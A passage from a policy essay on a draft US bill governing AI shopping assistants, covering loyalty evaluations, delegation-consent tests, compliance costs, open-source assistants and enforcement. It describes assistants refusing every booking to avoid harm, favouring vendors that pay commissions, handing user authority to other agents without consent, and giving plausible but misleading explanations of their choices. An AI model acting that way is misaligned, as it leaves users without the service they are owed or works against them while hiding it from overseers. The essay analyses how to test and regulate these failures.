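Providers can refuse to sign voluntary terms. A company that earns $50 on every hotel booking has a reason to refuse, and one that signs could promise loyalty in one clause and cap its liability at $120 in another. Voluntary terms seem most likely to spread where customers demand them, as law firms have done with their software suppliers. A traveller with a $20 subscription could not insist on such terms the way an employer buying assistants for 10,000 staff could.

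Standard wording would at least make it easier for willing providers to start. The European Law Institute is now working on its own wording. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes the project, a collaboration with UNCITRAL that covers deals between businesses as well as consumer purchases.

### Greenwood's loyalty test

A provider that promised loyalty would need a way to check whether its assistant was loyal. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 47 scenarios. The final judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases, or 82.5%.

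That is weak evidence about current assistants, because the model is more than two years old and was never among the strongest. The sample is also small. Even if the 40 cases were a random sample of consumer requests, a pass rate of 82.5% would be compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 91%.

Only three scenarios tested conflicts between the user and a vendor, the problem that matters most for the $50 commission. An assistant that wrongly favoured the vendor half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments are a better guide to how models behave when a sponsor pays.

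The more useful lesson from Greenwood's test may be about over-refusal, where an assistant turns down a request that a loyal agent would carry out. An assistant that refused to book any hotel would never take a secret commission, leak a passport number or hand money to an insolvent company. But it would be useless, and a human agent who did the same would have failed to do the job they had accepted. Such an assistant would get full marks on a test that counts only harmful actions, so loyalty tests also need scenarios where the assistant should go ahead.

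### Testing the delegation clause

A high score for general loyalty would be weak evidence of how an assistant handles onward delegation. The assistant might reject a vendor's bribe and still let another company's agent choose the hotel without asking the user. To test the June draft's clause, a provider could keep the hotel task the same and change only what the user has authorised.

| What the user has authorised | What the assistant should do |
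|---|---|
| A trip for less than $1,200 | Ask before letting the booking agent choose |
| Hotel bookings up to $700 through this named company | Hand over the booking without asking again |
| The same, but the user has since withdrawn it | Book the room itself or ask |
| Bookings through a different company | Ask |
| A trip that requires a currency conversion | Use the converter without asking |

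The second and last rows test for over-refusal. An assistant that asks the user every time would pass the other three rows, but its users would soon stop reading the questions.

The tester should also check whether the request for consent reaches the user if the booking agent tries to bring in a third company. The request might well get lost, as approval conditions often did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. In separate trials, the tester could offer the assistant a booking agent whose operator has not accepted the required duties, and count how often the assistant uses it anyway.

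Rare failures take many trials to find. If an assistant hands over authority without permission in 1% of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which is 67% for 40 trials and about 5% for 300. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 unauthorised handovers in a million bookings, so a provider handling that many can't rely on a few dozen test scenarios. It can run thousands of simulated bookings fairly cheaply, and it should repeat them whenever the model or the tools change.

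### Cost and small developers

Registration, record-keeping and consent screens cost money, and providers will pass at least some of that on to users. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on behavioural advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. Under the June draft, a platform may also charge agents whose requests exceed a reasonable threshold, so an assistant that compares many prices might cost its provider more than one that takes the first offer. The fee must be reasonably proportional to the platform's cost, complexity and risk, which should keep it small for ordinary price comparisons.

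Some of these costs would replace hidden ones, such as the extra $80 that the user paid for the hotel room.

A more serious objection is that fixed costs would burden small companies more. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 a year. A provider that handles a million bookings would pay 10 cents per booking, while a start-up with 2,000 bookings would pay $50, as much as the whole commission in the example. The 50 million threshold in the June draft protects small platforms but not small providers of agents, so a company with two employees would owe the same duties as Google. The bill could therefore entrench the large companies it is meant to expose to competition.

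The June draft allows the FTC to accept registration by self-attestation, which should be cheap. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear on whether the agent could use the platforms in the meantime, and a start-up might not survive a six-month wait.

The European Law Institute scales businesses' obligations to their size. That is reasonable for paperwork, audits and reporting, but it would be a poor way to treat loyalty. Losing $640 harms a user just as much when the company is small, and a company doesn't need a compliance department to refuse secret commissions.

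### Open-source assistants

Anyone with some technical skill can run an assistant on their own computer using freely available code. The June draft counts such a user as a provider, even if nobody else uses the assistant. The user would apparently have to register with the FTC before letting the assistant shop on a large platform. They would also have to maintain reasonable measures to ensure that their own software was loyal to them, and could not waive this protection.

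The rules have reason to cover these users, because a platform needs to know that a program asking to enter someone's account has that person's permission, and fraudsters could easily pretend to be hobbyists. But verifying permission does not require anyone to police what people do to themselves. The simplest repair would be to keep the authentication rules for self-run assistants and drop the duties that users would owe themselves. The duties of a booking agent that receives the user's authority should stay, because that agent belongs to someone else.

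The draft rules are less clear about people who write and publish the code. They define a provider as anyone who "operates or offers" an agent, which could include a volunteer who posts a shopping assistant online. Volunteers cannot monitor copies that strangers run and modify, so making them responsible for every copy would probably stop many from publishing. A company that hosts the same code for paying customers controls the copy it runs, so it has no good claim to an exemption.

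### Whether anyone could enforce the rules

Goodman doubts that the technology is ready for the bill. Investigators would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, but models' accounts of their own reasoning are not reliable enough. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. An agent must also work out what its user wants, and users may never have spelled out how they weigh price against quality, status and ethics. A plausible mistake about those preferences can look the same as favouring the provider's interests.

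This is a strong objection to enforcing loyalty by reading an assistant's explanations. In the hotel example, the model's explanation could always be that the $640 room seemed quieter. A regulator would do better to ignore the explanation and replay many bookings with and without the commission, using the method from Liu's *TourMart*.

The objection has less force against the delegation clause, because the provider's application can record both handovers and the user's consent. An investigator can compare the two lists without knowing how the model reasoned. Each recipient would owe the same duties, so each would also have to keep records, but the draft doesn't require a common identifier to link them. Without one, matching a complaint to the right entry in three companies' logs could take a long time.

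Certification might make enforcement cheaper, but it could also weaken it. Under the June draft, a certificate from a recognised body creates a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC can try to rebut. The draft bars the body from earning most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but the body could still earn nearly all of it from the industry as a whole, and strict certifiers may lose customers to lenient ones.

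Goodman's last concern is that the FTC may become more partisan, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The registration system lets the FTC decide which assistants may enter the largest platforms, and it could use that power to favour some companies or punish others. Letting users bring their own claims would make enforcement depend less on the FTC, although few people would sue over $50. A provider with a million bookings would have little reason to worry about such claims unless courts or legislators allowed users to combine them.
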